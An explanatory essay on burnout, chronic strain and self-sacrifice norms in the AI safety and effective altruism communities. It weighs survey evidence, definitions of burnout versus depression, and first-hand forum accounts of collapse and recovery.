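# Burnout, self-sacrifice and self-care in the AI safety community

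## What does it mean for work on AI safety to be psychologically sustainable?

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing severe harm. The people who work on it, fund it or train for it form a small, closely connected community, and many of them think their work could help prevent a catastrophe that, at worst, would kill everyone. Many also belong to circles that admire people who give up a lot for others. The high stakes and the admiration for sacrifice make it hard to say when someone has done enough for the day or the year. Members have written at length on their own forums about how this affects their mental health.

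### The community

The central fear is of existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In the usual account, companies will build AI systems that outperform people at nearly everything before anyone can reliably make them act as their designers intend (researchers call this the alignment problem), and people will then lose control of them. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that many members of the field expect superintelligent AI to disrupt or destroy humanity within a decade. Members call their estimates of when powerful AI will arrive "timelines", and those with short timelines expect it soon. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) describes the field expanding beyond alignment into technical governance and system safety, partly in response to critics who found the community ideologically uniform. So people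 can work in AI safety without expecting the end of the world, and presumably some do.

AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind employ safety researchers. Governments run institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, that test models. Non-profits such as Apollo Research, Redwood Research and METR study or evaluate AI systems from outside the companies, mostly with donors' money. The best-known donor is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Transformer, a publication that gets most of its funding from Coefficient, counted more than $205 million in Coefficient grants for work on advanced AI since January 2024.

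Newcomers often start on a fellowship of a few months, such as MATS, which pairs early-career researchers with mentors. Many then apply for another fellowship or for a grant to work independently, so insecure work is common. A reader replying to Julian Hazell's *Mental health challenges in the AI safety ecosystem* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, collected estimates of about 1,100 full-time workers at self-described AI safety organisations in 2025 and 2,000 to 2,500 research fellowship places in 2026. Temporary work is clearly a substantial part of the field, although the two figures are not directly comparable, because the first counts people employed at one time and the second counts places over a year, many of them short or part-time.

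The AI safety community has two main roots, the rationalist community and effective altruism (EA). Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute around 2000 and wrote about AI systems that improve themselves beyond human control. Many prominent researchers say those writings and his Harry Potter fan fiction drew them in. The rationalist community grew up around the forum LessWrong, with its centre in the San Francisco Bay Area. EA, a movement that tries to find and do what helps others most, first focused on malaria nets, deworming and kidney donation, and only later made AI one of its top priorities.

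Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* that these circles have merged into one "epistemic community", with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. In the typical path they describe, a computer science student joins a campus group, reads books such as *Superintelligence*, follows the forums' debates about doing the most good, and takes a job building language models at a technology company. In her spare time she reads safety papers on the same forums. By then one community has shaped her beliefs, her career and her free time. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) highlights the same study's point that members rely heavily on trust and reputation. This reliance gives each member a reason to care what the others think.

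EA in particular had a culture of visible sacrifice, in which members gave away income, gave up meat and lived frugally. Some of that is fading. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, an essay from inside the movement, describes a retreat of about 25 people at which three or four were vegetarian or vegan, where the writer would once have expected about 70 percent. The writer also complains that many former effective altruists now say only that they work on AI safety. This is one person's impression, and the writer admits to fictionalising the retreat. Habits around food and donations could also fade while habits around work remain.

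Private life and work overlap a great deal. Transformer reports that researchers, especially in EA and rationalist circles, sometimes live with, date and socialise online only with people in the community. Someone who wants to stop thinking about AI in the evening may find her housemates talking about it.

### Burnout and its neighbours

The standard account of burnout comes from the psychologist Christina Maslach. Maslach and Leiter (2016), in *Understanding the burnout experience*, define it as a prolonged response to chronic interpersonal stress on the job, with three dimensions:

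- exhaustion, the loss of energy;
- cynicism, a detached or hostile attitude to the work and the people in it;
- inefficacy, the sense of accomplishing little.

Early researchers assumed that people who burn out first tire from overload, then pull back, and then start to feel like failures.

Maslach and Leiter don't consider exhaustion alone to be burnout. They call someone who is only exhausted "overextended", and they report that people who are only cynical come closer to the full syndrome. A researcher who sleeps five hours a night but still thinks her project is the most important thing in the world is overextended. A colleague who keeps reasonable hours but has come to think the whole field is pointless, and can't bring himself to open his messages, is probably nearer to burnout, though anyone looking only for tiredness will miss it.

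The World Health Organization (WHO) uses almost the same three dimensions in ICD-11, the eleventh revision of its International Classification of Diseases. WHO's *Burn-out an "occupational phenomenon"* (2019) describes burnout as the result of chronic workplace stress "that has not been successfully managed", and lists it as a reason people contact health services, not as a medical condition. Healio's *WHO adds burnout to ICD-11* (2019) notes that the entry excludes adjustment disorder, stress disorders and anxiety disorders. WHO also applies the term only to working life, so the definition fits paid employees better than it fits a student who runs a campus AI safety group unpaid.

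Neither definition has an agreed threshold, and a percentage for burnout means very little unless one knows what question people answered. *Beliefs about burnout* (Bianchi and Schonfeld, 2024) cites a study of nearly 7,000 surgical trainees in which the share with burnout ranged from 3 to 91 percent, depending on the cutoff the researchers used. The lack of an agreed threshold also helps explain why *Burnout subtypes in the German working population* puts burnout at 4 to 7 percent of workers, while a Gallup survey put it as high as 76 percent in the United States.

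Depression does have diagnostic criteria. Baka, Prusik and Grala (2025) give the American ones in *Burnout or Depression*. A person must have at least five of nine symptoms, such as low mood, loss of interest, disturbed sleep, fatigue and excessive guilt, for most of the day, nearly every day, for at least two weeks, and the symptoms must significantly impair their functioning. Depression also affects all of a person's life, whereas defenders of the concept of burnout understand it as concerning the job.

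Researchers disagree about whether burnout and depression are separate conditions. Bianchi and co-workers pooled 14 samples totaling 12,417 people and found a correlation of 0.80 between exhaustion and depressive symptoms. Another synthesis, of 69 studies, found 0.55. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so these results imply about 64 and 30 percent. Maslach and Leiter had already objected to an earlier study that found a correlation of 0.77. They pointed out that five of the nine items on its depression questionnaire concerned fatigue and that its burnout scale measured mostly fatigue, so the researchers had partly measured the same thing twice. Baka and colleagues then tested a random sample of 9,793 Polish police officers and found that exhaustion, disengagement from work and depression were closely related but statistically distinct.

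I would be a mistake to wait for a verdict before acting on any of this.

Burnout and depression can call for different help. Bianchi and Schonfeld warn that people whose depression is mistaken for burnout may get the wrong treatment, with suicide as the worst outcome. A researcher who dreads work but enjoys a weekend in the mountains fits the usual picture of burnout. If she no longer enjoys the mountains either, she has good reason to see a doctor.

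Anxiety disorders involve fear or worry that is excessive, persistent and hard to control. "Excessive" is difficult to apply in AI safety, because a clinician judging whether worry about human extinction is excessive has to take some view of how likely extinction is. Effects on sleep, concentration and daily functioning are easier to assess.

Many people in the field seem to fit none of these categories. In a 2026 interview for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in EA, Spencer Greenberg, who runs the self-improvement site ClearerThinking, described a small survey. He said few respondents appeared to have a clinical disorder, but most found the work psychologically hard. Hazell uses the term "chronic strain" for the common pattern, in which people keep functioning but have lasting trouble with rest, motivation and limits. It isn't listed in any diagnostic manual, and people can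 have it for years while appearing to do their jobs very well.

### Ideals, norms and demands

People can struggle to rest because of their own convictions, the people around them or their boss. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account of social norms helps to separate these causes. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Norms in the Wild*, she holds that a norm is a rule people prefer to follow on condition that they have certain expectations. Empirical expectations are about what others do, and normative expectations are about what others think one ought to do. A social norm in the full sense needs both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* describes how such expectations can be self-fulfilling, because people who conform are also seen conforming by others. A self-sacrifice norm is a shared expectation, spoken or not, that good members give up rest, money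 or relationships for the cause.

Suppose a researcher named Hanna tests language models for a non-profit in Berkeley, and she cancels the two-week trip to Portugal she had booked for August.

Someone working on AI safety might cancel a two-week holiday because she thinks her work in that time could affect whether humanity survives, and that she has no right to spend it on a beach. This is a private ideal, because she would cancel even if everyone else in her office took a holiday and nobody ever learned what she had done.

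Or she may keep working because of a norm on her team. Nobody has taken more than a long weekend all year, and she expects her colleagues to think her less serious if she does. If she learned that they had all booked August off and hoped she would too, she would go.

In the last version, Hanna's director refuses her leave because the director wants a model tested before its release. Hanna's views on extinction and her friends' opinions hardly matter here, since she would fly if the director approved the leave. The demand comes from her employer, and a better leave policy would fix it, but that policy wouldn't help the version of Hanna who thinks holidays are wrong.

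People's motives for working hard are often mixed. Luisa Rodriguez, who conducted the 80,000 Hours interview, said she had told herself that she wanted to work harder purely for impact, then noticed that she also wanted people to admire her and her manager to think well of her. Greenberg suspected that some people compete over who can work the hardest, though he doubted that anyone would want the community to be like that. If he is right, the norm may rest on a misreading, in which colleagues who all want a holiday keep working because each takes the others' presence as a sign of conviction.

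A community can also help form a person's private ideals. Someone who joined a campus group at nineteen may have absorbed its expectations so fully that she would now follow them alone on an island, which by Bicchieri's test makes them a private ideal. Such expectations are not unique to AI safety. Maslach and Leiter describe health care, teaching and social services as occupations whose norms are to be selfless, work long hours and put others first.

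### What "sustainable" means

Work on AI safety is psychologically sustainable when a person can keep up its pace, and the way of life that goes with it, for years, and would still choose them on reflection. Greenberg, in the summary of the interview by Rodriguez (2026), borrows the phrase "dirty fuel" for driving oneself by harsh self-criticism, which he says often works but takes a tremendous psychological toll. Someone who drives herself this way for twenty years and wishes she hadn't does not meet this definition, and neither does someone who knowingly chooses a pace she can keep up for only eighteen months. A person who works sixty hours a week, sleeps well and is happy with the arrangement may meet it. People with very short timelines will object to the words "for years", since they don't expect to have that long.

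Hazell gives two separate reasons to care about sustainability. Stressed and anxious people find it hard to be productive, and being distraught is bad for people in itself. The two reasons usually support the same choices, so it is easy to argue only from productivity in a community that prizes results. This leads to instrumental self-care, which means looking after oneself only because it makes one more useful to the cause. That rationale fails when the two reasons conflict. If a miserable researcher produced more than a contented one, concern for the work alone would justify the misery. And a person who leaves the field and is happier for it has gained something, even if the field is worse off without her.

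Writers on the subject disagree throughout about what causes the distress. One explanation is moral ideals. Rodriguez writes that when the stakes are human survival, a weekend off "can feel morally indefensible". Another is social pressure, in the form of the competition that Greenberg suspected. A third is ordinary working conditions, argued most sharply by a reader replying to Hazell, who finds the talk of a special moral burden partly true but also flattering. This reader points out that long hours, perfectionism, rivalry for status and uncertain careers also wear people down in early-career academia, where the distress can be explained without reference to the end of the world. Another reader answered that AI safety has more money than academia and fewer of its structural problems, so similar distress must have some further source. Someone else questioned that premise, since many people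 in the field go from one short-term job to the next.

The WHO defines burnout as a result of workplace stress, so anyone who uses the word in that sense has already half accepted the third answer, perhaps without noticing. Bianchi and Schonfeld think the evidence for that link is weak even in ordinary jobs. They cite an analysis of 48 longitudinal studies, covering 26,319 people, that found only small effects of job stressors on burnout. This leaves room for other causes, but it isn't evidence that moral ideals in particular are one of them.

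The rival explanations predict different things. If ideals cause most of the harm, a researcher with a permanent contract and a good manager should be about as worn down as a fellow on a three-month stipend who has the same beliefs. If working conditions cause most of it, the fellow should be much worse off. If social pressure matters, people who move away from the Bay Area but keep the same job and beliefs should find that they can take a holiday.

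## How common are burnout and strain among people who work on AI safety?

Nobody seems to have asked a representative sample of AI safety workers whether they are burned out, so there is no reliable estimate of how common burnout is. The closest is a small 2026 survey that covered AI safety and several other causes. The other sources are older surveys of effective altruists, a newspaper report about one government institute, and many posts by community members about their own state of mind. Most of these sources suggest that strain is widespread, but they draw heavily on people who had some reason to speak up.

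### The 2026 survey

Spencer Greenberg's team ran the survey to prepare for his conversation with Luisa Rodriguez on the 80,000 Hours podcast in July 2026. They questioned people who work on problems that EA considers important and neglected, including existential risk, factory farming and building the EA community. Between about 60 and 110 people answered each question, since some questions were optional and some respondents didn't finish. Most were aged 25 to 45 and had spent less than ten years in their field. Greenberg gave no separate figures for AI safety, so it is impossible to tell whether people in that field were doing better or worse than the other respondents.

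The team showed respondents a list of psychological challenges and asked which ones they faced in their work. The median respondent picked six.

| Challenge | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Trouble switching off from work | 68% |
| Imposter syndrome (a private fear of not being good enough for one's position) | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry about the work | 54% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% |
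| Hopelessness or depression | 29% |
| Relationship difficulties connected to the work | 28% |
| Fear of death, one's own or other people's | 22% |

Few of these respondents had clinical disorders, and the table is consistent with that. People can worry about work without having an anxiety disorder, and the team put hopelessness and depression in a single category because the two often go together. A researcher who thinks humanity will probably lose control of AI could choose that category while eating, sleeping and seeing her friends as usual.

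The burnout figure is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Greenberg described it as the share with "some experience with burnout", and added that the word can mean anything from lost motivation to being too stressed to function. The figure could therefore include people who had one terrible period and have been fine since, as well as people who are merely tired, whom Maslach and Leiter would call overextended.

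Lists also remind people of problems they wouldn't otherwise have mentioned. When Greenberg's team asked respondents to describe their difficulties in their own words, the shares were much lower. About 9 percent mentioned fear of death, compared with 22 percent who picked it from the list. About 13 percent mentioned either loneliness or relationship trouble, while 32 percent picked loneliness from the list. But open questions understate how common problems are, because people leave out those that are minor or too private to type. Greenberg gave no open-answer figure for burnout. If the burnout share fell in the same proportion, it would be around a quarter, but there is no particular reason to expect that.

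Respondents also rated how difficult the work had been for their mental health, on a scale that started at zero. The scale measured only perceived harm, so anyone who had benefited had to choose "none" or write a comment, and a couple of people complained about this.

### How much weight the 59 percent can carry

Suppose that 80 people answered the burnout question, which is around the middle of the range that Greenberg gave. If they were a random sample of a large population, the usual 95 percent margin of error would be

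1.96 × √(0.59 × 0.41 / 80) ≈ 0.11,

or about 11 percentage points either way. The true share would then plausibly lie between 48 and 70 percent. With 60 answers the margin grows to about 12 points, and with 110 it falls to about 9. That is good enough to say that burnout, in the loose sense of the question, is common in the population sampled. It isn't good enough to rank the problems. With 80 answers each person counts for 1.25 points, so the gap between imposter syndrome at 60 percent and burnout at 59 is about one respondent.

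The margin of error only accounts for chance in random sampling, and the respondents weren't randomly sampled. They chose to fill in a questionnaire about psychological difficulty. Greenberg didn't say in the interview how many people had the chance to take part, so the 400 in this example is invented. Suppose the team invited 400 people and 80 replied. Then 59 percent of the replies would be 47 burned-out people. The true rate among the 400 would be 12 percent if none of the 320 who didn't reply were burned out, and 92 percent if all of them were.

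Neither extreme is believable. If the people who did not reply were burned out half as often as those who did, the rate would be about 35 percent, though this figure also rests on a guess. Recruiting ten times as many volunteers in the same way would cut the margin of error to about 3 points, but researchers would still have to guess how often people who did not volunteer were burned out.

It isn't clear whether the survey figure is too high or too low. People with a problem are more interested in a survey about it, which pushes the figure up. But people too overwhelmed to answer email are unlikely to open a questionnaire, and those who burned out and left the field aren't in the surveyed population, so both groups' absence pushes the figure down. The finding of few clinical disorders has the same weakness. It is rather reassuring if troubled people were keener to respond, but much less so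 if the people with the worst depression had already stopped working.

### Surveys of effective altruists since 2018

People in EA had been surveying their own mental health for some years before Greenberg's survey. Danica Willbanks created and ran the first of these surveys in 2018, with help from EA members in Spain, to find out how common mental health problems were in the movement and what effects they had. 303 people responded. According to *Data Analysis* (2019), 45 percent of respondents had been diagnosed with at least one mental disorder from the survey's list, and 71 percent either had a diagnosis or suspected they should have one. The comparison figure for the general population was no higher than about 25 percent in any country where EA had a presence.

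*EA Mental Health Survey Results and Analysis*, the forum post that presented the results, concludes that selection must explain the gap, but that the data can't show whether EA attracts people with mental disorders or the survey did. There are signs that the survey was partly responsible. About 12 percent of its respondents described their gender as something other than male or female or declined to answer, against roughly 4 percent in the general EA survey of the same year, so they were not typical of the movement. The comparison was also somewhat unfair because respondents reported every diagnosis they had ever received, while national figures of this kind normally count people who have a disorder in a given year. The post warns readers not to take its point estimates at face value.

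An analysis of the 2018 data tested whether people more involved in EA had more mental illness, as might be expected if EA made people ill. It ran 20 regressions of mental illness on measures of involvement, such as attending meetings or giving to recommended charities. Most showed slightly better health among the more involved, but none was statistically significant. With 303 people, the analysis could easily have missed a modest effect in either direction, and the sample left out people whom EA had made ill enough to leave.

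The next survey, *2021 EA Mental Health Survey Results*, reports on 352 responses from community members who were already struggling. The organisers wanted to learn what kinds of help these people needed. They said plainly that they were not measuring prevalence again, which people who quote the figures tend to overlook, and they removed four early respondents who said they had no mental health problem. Of the 322 people who answered the question about what they could use support with, 65.8 percent chose anxiety, 60.2 percent depression and 49.1 percent burnout.

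The 49 percent from 2021 and the 59 percent from 2026 don't show that burnout is getting worse, because they measure different things. The first is the share of people with mental health problems who wanted help with burnout, and the second is the share of people working on certain causes who had some experience of it. The 2021 figure does show that a substantial share of struggling members want help with burnout, though more want help with anxiety and depression, which a doctor can diagnose. That is somewhat at odds with Greenberg's finding that few people had clinical disorders. Recruitment probably accounts for much of the difference, since the 2021 organisers looked for people in difficulty and let them diagnose themselves.

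Later surveys invited a wider range of people. *The EA Mental Health & Productivity Survey 2023* was a joint effort by Rethink Wellbeing, which runs mental health programmes for effective altruists, with two other support projects and two independent members. It was open to anyone who wanted to improve or maintain their mental health or productivity, whether or not they had a problem. Rethink Wellbeing's *EA Mental Health & Productivity Survey 2026* is open to every adult who engages with EA in any way, "whether you're thriving, struggling, or somewhere in between", and its results are due on the EA Forum in 2026. The wider invitation should bring in more contented people than the 2021 survey did. But respondents still choose whether to take part, and a survey of everyone who engages with EA will include many people who have never worked on AI.

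### Staff on leave at the UK AI Security Institute

On 22 September 2026 the Financial Times reported that several employees of the UK AI Security Institute had taken leave or received professional counselling because of psychological difficulties. Four people with knowledge of the matter told the newspaper about intensive rounds of testing before the release of each new generation of models, and pointed to how much faster than expected the technology was spreading and improving. Lee Won-ji (이원지, 2026) relayed the story in *우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가* ("Are we making a monster?"), an article in the South Korean newspaper Electronic Times.

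The report gives evidence of people becoming unwell enough to stop work, which the surveys mostly lack. Greenberg's respondents were largely still functioning, but the two accounts are compatible because a survey of current workers is likely to miss employees on sick leave.

However, "several" is a poor guide to how common this is. In any large office a few people will be off with stress at a given moment, so an outsider would need the institute's headcount and normal rate of absence to know whether this was unusual. The story also reached the press partly because the institute is a public body with ordinary employment, where colleagues notice when someone goes on leave. A fellow on a three-month stipend who becomes unable to work may have no employer to take leave from. She may finish the programme badly or not apply for the next one, and the press is unlikely to report it.

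The account also doesn't separate fear from workload. Testing a model against a release deadline would be tiring even if the model were harmless. The staff may have been worn out by the deadlines, by their findings, or by having to meet the deadlines while believing those findings.

### People who feel better for the work

Some of Greenberg's respondents said their anxiety fell once they started working on the problem. They found doing something, even something small, easier to bear than dreading the outcome and doing nothing. At least one said hopelessness had been among their worst difficulties before they started and had largely gone away since. This did not surprise Greenberg, who compared it to behavioural activation, a treatment for depression in which patients schedule activities they used to value and do them even when they expect no enjoyment. The treatment often breaks the cycle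 of low mood and withdrawal.

This affects how to read the other figures, because people who believe that AI may kill everyone carry that belief into any job. Their anxiety should be compared with how anxious they would be if they worked on something else, and some seem to be less anxious working on AI safety. AI safety workers could therefore have a high rate of anxiety even if the work is good for them. It is unknown how many people this describes, since the interview includes no count. People who felt worse after starting the work also had more reason to leave before anyone surveyed them.

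The largest body of evidence on this side concerns EA as a whole. The *EA Survey 2022* asked respondents how EA had affected their mental health. 3,567 people completed it, more than thirty times as many as completed Greenberg's. Wise, Low and Darnell (2025) report in *Positive effects of EA on mental health* that most respondents described the effect as neutral or positive. All three work on the community health team at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which promotes the movement, but part of their job is to hear from members who are having a bad time. Low wrote that she had expected more negative answers because so many unhappy people had come to her.

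They found no significant differences by gender, race or level of engagement, or between people focused on present-day causes and those focused on longtermist ones, which are chosen for their effect on the distant future. Most EA members who work on existential risk from AI are longtermists, so this last comparison is the closest the survey comes to covering AI safety. Sleegers and Moss (2023), who analysed the survey's questions on satisfaction, retention and mental health, also found that people who favoured longtermist causes were more satisfied with the community. These findings don't fit the idea that worrying about extinction makes EA members noticeably unhappy. But favouring a cause is less demanding than working long hours on it, so the findings may not apply to people who work on AI safety.

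One commenter on the post suspected that people overrate the benefits of whatever they have chosen to do, and gave smoking as an extreme example. Low conceded that the true picture might be more negative for this reason. Another commenter wondered whether EA does little harm to people who arrive in good health but more to those already prone to guilt or worry. If so, a reassuring average could hide a badly affected minority. Low had no data that could answer this question.

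Wise and her co-authors raise the objection that people who left EA after bad experiences were less likely to take the survey. Low replied that if many people found EA too hard and left after a couple of years, the long-standing members who remained should report better effects than newcomers. Newcomers instead reported slightly larger improvements. This is some evidence against the objection, although strain that builds up over the years could cancel out the effect of unhappy people leaving. The therapists Rodriguez consulted for the interview told her that burnout becomes more common the longer their patients work on these problems. Low mentioned that Rethink Priorities, a research organisation in the movement, had funding for work that might provide information about former members, which would be a more direct test.

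The survey is also a few years old. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was one of EA's biggest donors, collapsed in late 2022, and fear of AI has grown a great deal since. Wise and colleagues acknowledge that both may have changed how common these problems are. As far as they know, nobody has compared effective altruists with similar people outside the movement. Conscientious people who worry about the world's problems might have worried about climate change instead if they hadn't joined.

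The EA Survey and Greenberg's survey don't contradict each other, because their questions were different. A woman who moved cities for an AI safety job might have found her closest friends and a sense of purpose there, but also be unable to stop checking her messages late at night. She could truthfully report in the EA Survey that the movement had improved her mental health, and in Greenberg's that she struggled to switch off.

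### Who writes on the forums

Much of the impression that the community is full of exhausted people comes from its forums, where posts about despair are easy to find but people rarely write about a normal week. An employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, speaking only for himself, argued that the forums give a badly distorted picture. In his experience, people with jobs at EA organisations mostly worked fairly hard for a fairly standard number of hours, and married, had children and went on holiday at ordinary rates. He saw despair far more often in people whose main contact with the movement was online. He thought this was because a job gives someone a definite share of the problem to deal with, while people who only read about it can feel responsible for all of it.

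Another member disagreed about the hours, saying that the people they knew well at several organisations, including Redwood Research, worked more than 45 hours a week by default. This member thought that employees who posted a lot worked less, if anything, because the others were busy. Both writers were generalising from friends and colleagues, and long hours are not the same as burnout. But if both are partly right, the forums over-represent unhappy people without a clear role and under-represent overworked people who have one. Any survey that recruits through the community's own channels is likely to have a similar problem, including the 2021 survey, whose organisers advertised it through Slack channels, Facebook groups and the EA newsletter.

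## How can a wish to help turn into exhaustion?

The forum posts are weak evidence of how common burnout is, but they contain the most detailed descriptions of how it happens. Most of the writers were involved in EA, and some worked on AI safety. Few blame long hours alone, but they disagree about the other causes, and so about what would help.

### Living by the wrong list

In *My Model Of EA Burnout* (2023), Logan Strohl argues that burnout usually comes from spending a long time trying to satisfy the values a person thinks she should have while neglecting the values she does have. Strohl uses "value" to mean a drive that moves a person to choose one action over another. Strohl imagines someone with eleven of these drives who learns that a catastrophe might kill everyone and then draws up a new list of seven values to live by.

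| What moves the person | What happens to it on the new list |
|---|---|
| The wellbeing of others, personal longevity | Both stay |
| Power | Gives way to impact |
| Social harmony | Gives way to collaboration |
| Accuracy | Gives way to empiricism |
| Abundance, novelty, beauty, growth, comfort, excitement | No clear counterpart |

The new list also includes openness and calibration, which means being as confident as the evidence warrants.

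The person's reasoning is fine at first. If everyone dies, nobody will enjoy beauty or comfort, so preventing the catastrophe serves everything she already values. Over a couple of years, she changes her career, friends and hobbies to fit that goal. She gives up designing computer games, which gave her plenty of novelty, beauty, growth and excitement, because it doesn't help prevent the catastrophe.

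In Strohl's view, she goes wrong by assuming that the new values will motivate her just because they are useful. She may be right that collaborating would help prevent a disaster, but that doesn't mean she will feel motivated to do it. Someone who loves being at ease among friends may get nothing from a well-run project meeting. Six of her eleven drives now have little place in her life, and three others have only a substitute. Gradually she becomes unable to act at all, even when she is alone and free to do what she likes. Strohl, who writes from experience, thinks recovery takes years, perhaps a decade.

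Some readers recognised the neglect in themselves but not the mistake. One knew that he wanted to play video games, go hiking and find a girlfriend, but treated those wants as annoyances to deal with after saving the world. Another pointed out that people often can't tell a value from a habit. A woman who gives up photography to work on AI safety may be suppressing something she loves or dropping a hobby that no longer meant much to her.

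This is a serious problem for the model, because if photography counts as a true value only once she has burned out, the model can explain any case afterwards but can't predict who will burn out. A fair test would be to ask newcomers what they enjoy before they change their lives, and then see who burns out. Strohl doesn't claim to have the whole explanation, and added a note saying so after a reader argued that burnout often comes from feeling responsible for an outcome without having the power to change it.

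### When helping becomes a debt

Tyler Alterman, who helped found the EA Global conferences, has published an account of his collapse. He describes wanting to help, then needing to help, then living to help, then wanting to die, and finally wanting to help again.

Alterman's need to help began with an article that put the cost of saving a child's life at about $800, which he could raise in roughly two hours. He reasoned that if he watched a film instead, a child would die and he would be a murderer. He worked 12 to 14 hours a day, weekends included. He stopped making art, seeing old friends and calling his mother, gave up his hope of becoming a father, and judged other effective altruists who had not done the same. When he urged the article's writer to make the same argument about time, the writer declined and warned him that nobody can live that way without going crazy.

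After a couple of years he began to tire, so he let some pleasures back in, but only as maintenance. This was an unusually pure case of instrumental self-care. While he watched films or wrote poems, part of him wanted them to refresh him faster. He danced beside a lake in Oakland and wondered how to make the dancing useful. The old pleasures no longer restored him, and eventually he lost the will to live.

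From 2018 to 2021 he spent most of his time lying on mattresses. He tried therapy, antidepressants, exercise, meditation and much else, but he objected to all of them because they might work, and if he recovered he would have to turn himself back into an instrument. A helper who sees only exhaustion could easily miss that someone in this position has a reason to stay ill.

Alterman's recovery started with a thought experiment by the philosopher Peter Singer, in which a passer-by can save a drowning child with little sacrifice. Alterman imagined that the universe had declared him permanently good whatever he did, and asked himself whether he would still want to save the child. He found that he would, and decided that he had been using obligation as a whip to make himself do something he already wanted to do. Once he stopped, helping became one of several things he cared about for their own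 sake, along with love, music and dancing.

Alterman's diagnosis differs from Strohl's. He had tried to give up his purpose but couldn't, because it was as much a part of him as his love of music. He concluded that helping was one of his true values, and that the damage came from treating it as a debt that outranked everything else.

It is less clear that his philosophical conclusion cured him. *An adventure through burnout, guilt, and moral obligation* tells a similar story with the opposite conclusion. Its writer, an animal activist, also took Singer's drowning child argument to heart, came to believe that anything short of maximum effort was a moral failure, and burned out in 2023 after a painful breakup. The writer then travelled for months, feeling selfish for doing so and pressing the argument on strangers in hostels. The writer eventually traced the guilt to a childhood spent alone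 while both parents cared for a severely ill brother, when being good seemed the only way to earn attention. The writer still accepts Singer's principle and has gone back to activism.

Both recovered, although only one of them rejected the obligation. Both also stopped using good deeds to prove their own worth, which may matter more than their views on the obligation. Or they may have started to recover for other reasons and only then been able to think clearly about guilt. Excessive guilt is a symptom of depression, so Alterman's guilt in his worst years may have been partly an effect of his illness.

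### Constant alarm

To prepare for the 80,000 Hours interview, Rodriguez spoke to a couple of therapists who mostly treat people working on existential risk. They said that some patients feel a high when they first take the ideas seriously, because they have learned something important and have a chance to act on it. Then they settle into a low-level sense of emergency, in which they scan for danger, check the news and social media compulsively, and feel that they can't slow down during a crisis.

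In *6 non-obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety*, Igor Ivanov, a psychotherapist who works with people in AI safety, describes a client, with identifying details changed. The client, a scientist at an AI lab, constantly checks what AI safety influencers are posting on Twitter, spends hours on LessWrong and listens to podcasts about AI. The topic has taken over his life and become part of his identity.

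All this checking doesn't wear the fear out, even though people usually become less afraid of things they face repeatedly. Greenberg explained why using the example of a friend who flies regularly and is still terrified of flying. The friend studies the weather reports before every trip and cancels if the forecast looks doubtful. After each uneventful flight, he learns only that flying is safe if the weather is perfect and he watches it constantly, which gives him a reason to keep watching.

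Rodriguez objected that flying is safe and existential risks aren't, but the explanation applies to real dangers too. Reading every post about a new model doesn't make a researcher safer, and Greenberg guessed that at least 97 percent of the time such checking only reminds people of a danger they already knew about. He recommended choosing a few trusted sources and ignoring the rest, and he subscribes to a service that sends him one news story a day. Somebody whose job is to follow AI policy would need more news than that, but probably wouldn't need to read it late at night.

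The therapists said that as people stay in the field, the alarm often turns into a cycle in which they sprint, neglect their own needs, crash, and start again once they have recovered enough to feel frightened. One survey respondent had swung between frantic work and being "deeply burnt out and procrastinating".

Guilt helps keep the cycle going. Greenberg thinks many high achievers learned when they were young that harsh self-criticism made them perform better, and are now afraid they would achieve nothing without it. Another respondent wrote that because the world's need is effectively unlimited, "no amount of work registers as enough". In most jobs, by contrast, a person can at least finish the task and feel relieved.

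Greenberg suggested trying other motives, such as curiosity or working with a friend, on small projects where failure would not matter much. He also asked Rodriguez to imagine a dial that controlled how much fear she felt. She had just said her fear seemed proportionate to the danger, but she immediately realised she would turn it far down, though not to zero. So a person can think her fear is proportionate and still see that feeling this much of it is useless to her.

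A few clinicians' impressions are weak evidence for the whole sequence, especially since therapists mostly see people who are doing badly. At least one first-hand account fits the sequence. In *Escaping the anxiety trap*, a senior employee of a well-known EA organisation describes having severe, chronic anxiety for the first time, which eventually led to a deep depression. But many people in the field are anxious for years and never crash, and the therapists' account doesn't explain how they differ from those who do.

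### Losing hope

*Burnout, depression, and AI safety*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that burnout in the field usually comes from a lack of hope rather than overwork. People are working on something they expect to fail, and they expect to die if it does. A small chance of an enormous benefit may justify the work in theory, but the post argues that such calculations don't motivate people.

Hopelessness can also be a symptom of depression, and the post offers two ways to tell which came first. If a researcher also feels hopeless about other things, such as her friendships and her plans for the summer, the hopelessness is probably a symptom. And if she was cheerful for three years while believing that AI safety would probably fail, that belief is unlikely to explain why she feels terrible now.

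These checks are sensible, but depression can begin with one subject and spread to others, so a researcher who now feels hopeless about everything might have first felt hopeless about AI. The second check also works badly for people whose timelines have recently become much shorter, because believing we are probably doomed in four years is different from believing we are probably doomed in forty.

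According to the post, hopelessness is the usual cause, but Greenberg's survey casts doubt on that. In the survey, 59 percent of respondents picked burnout and 29 percent picked hopelessness or depression. Even if everyone who picked hopelessness or depression also picked burnout, about half of the people with some experience of burnout did not pick hopelessness. Some of them may have been hopeless once and recovered. Still, hopelessness looks more like one common route to burnout than the main one.

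People who are optimistic about humanity may still burn out because they suspect that their own project is useless. In *Jessica McCurdy's Shortform*, McCurdy, who supports EA student groups, doubts that a hard-working culture was what burned people out. She points instead to their uncertainty about whether their programmes were worth anything, along with frequent reorganisations and neglected motivation. She bases this view on about four cases and some conversations.

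### Being unable to leave

People who feel bad in a job normally try to fix it and then quit, and none of these explanations accounts for those who stay. Stefan Torges (2026) takes up this question in *You’re not burning out because you’re tired*. He describes burnout as an imbalance in which people put more into their work than they get back in meaning, autonomy, connection and a sense of accomplishment. Someone whose work supplies these things can work 70 hours a week without burning out, while someone else gradually burns out on 35. But he thinks the imbalance rarely causes serious burnout unless something also stops the person from leaving.

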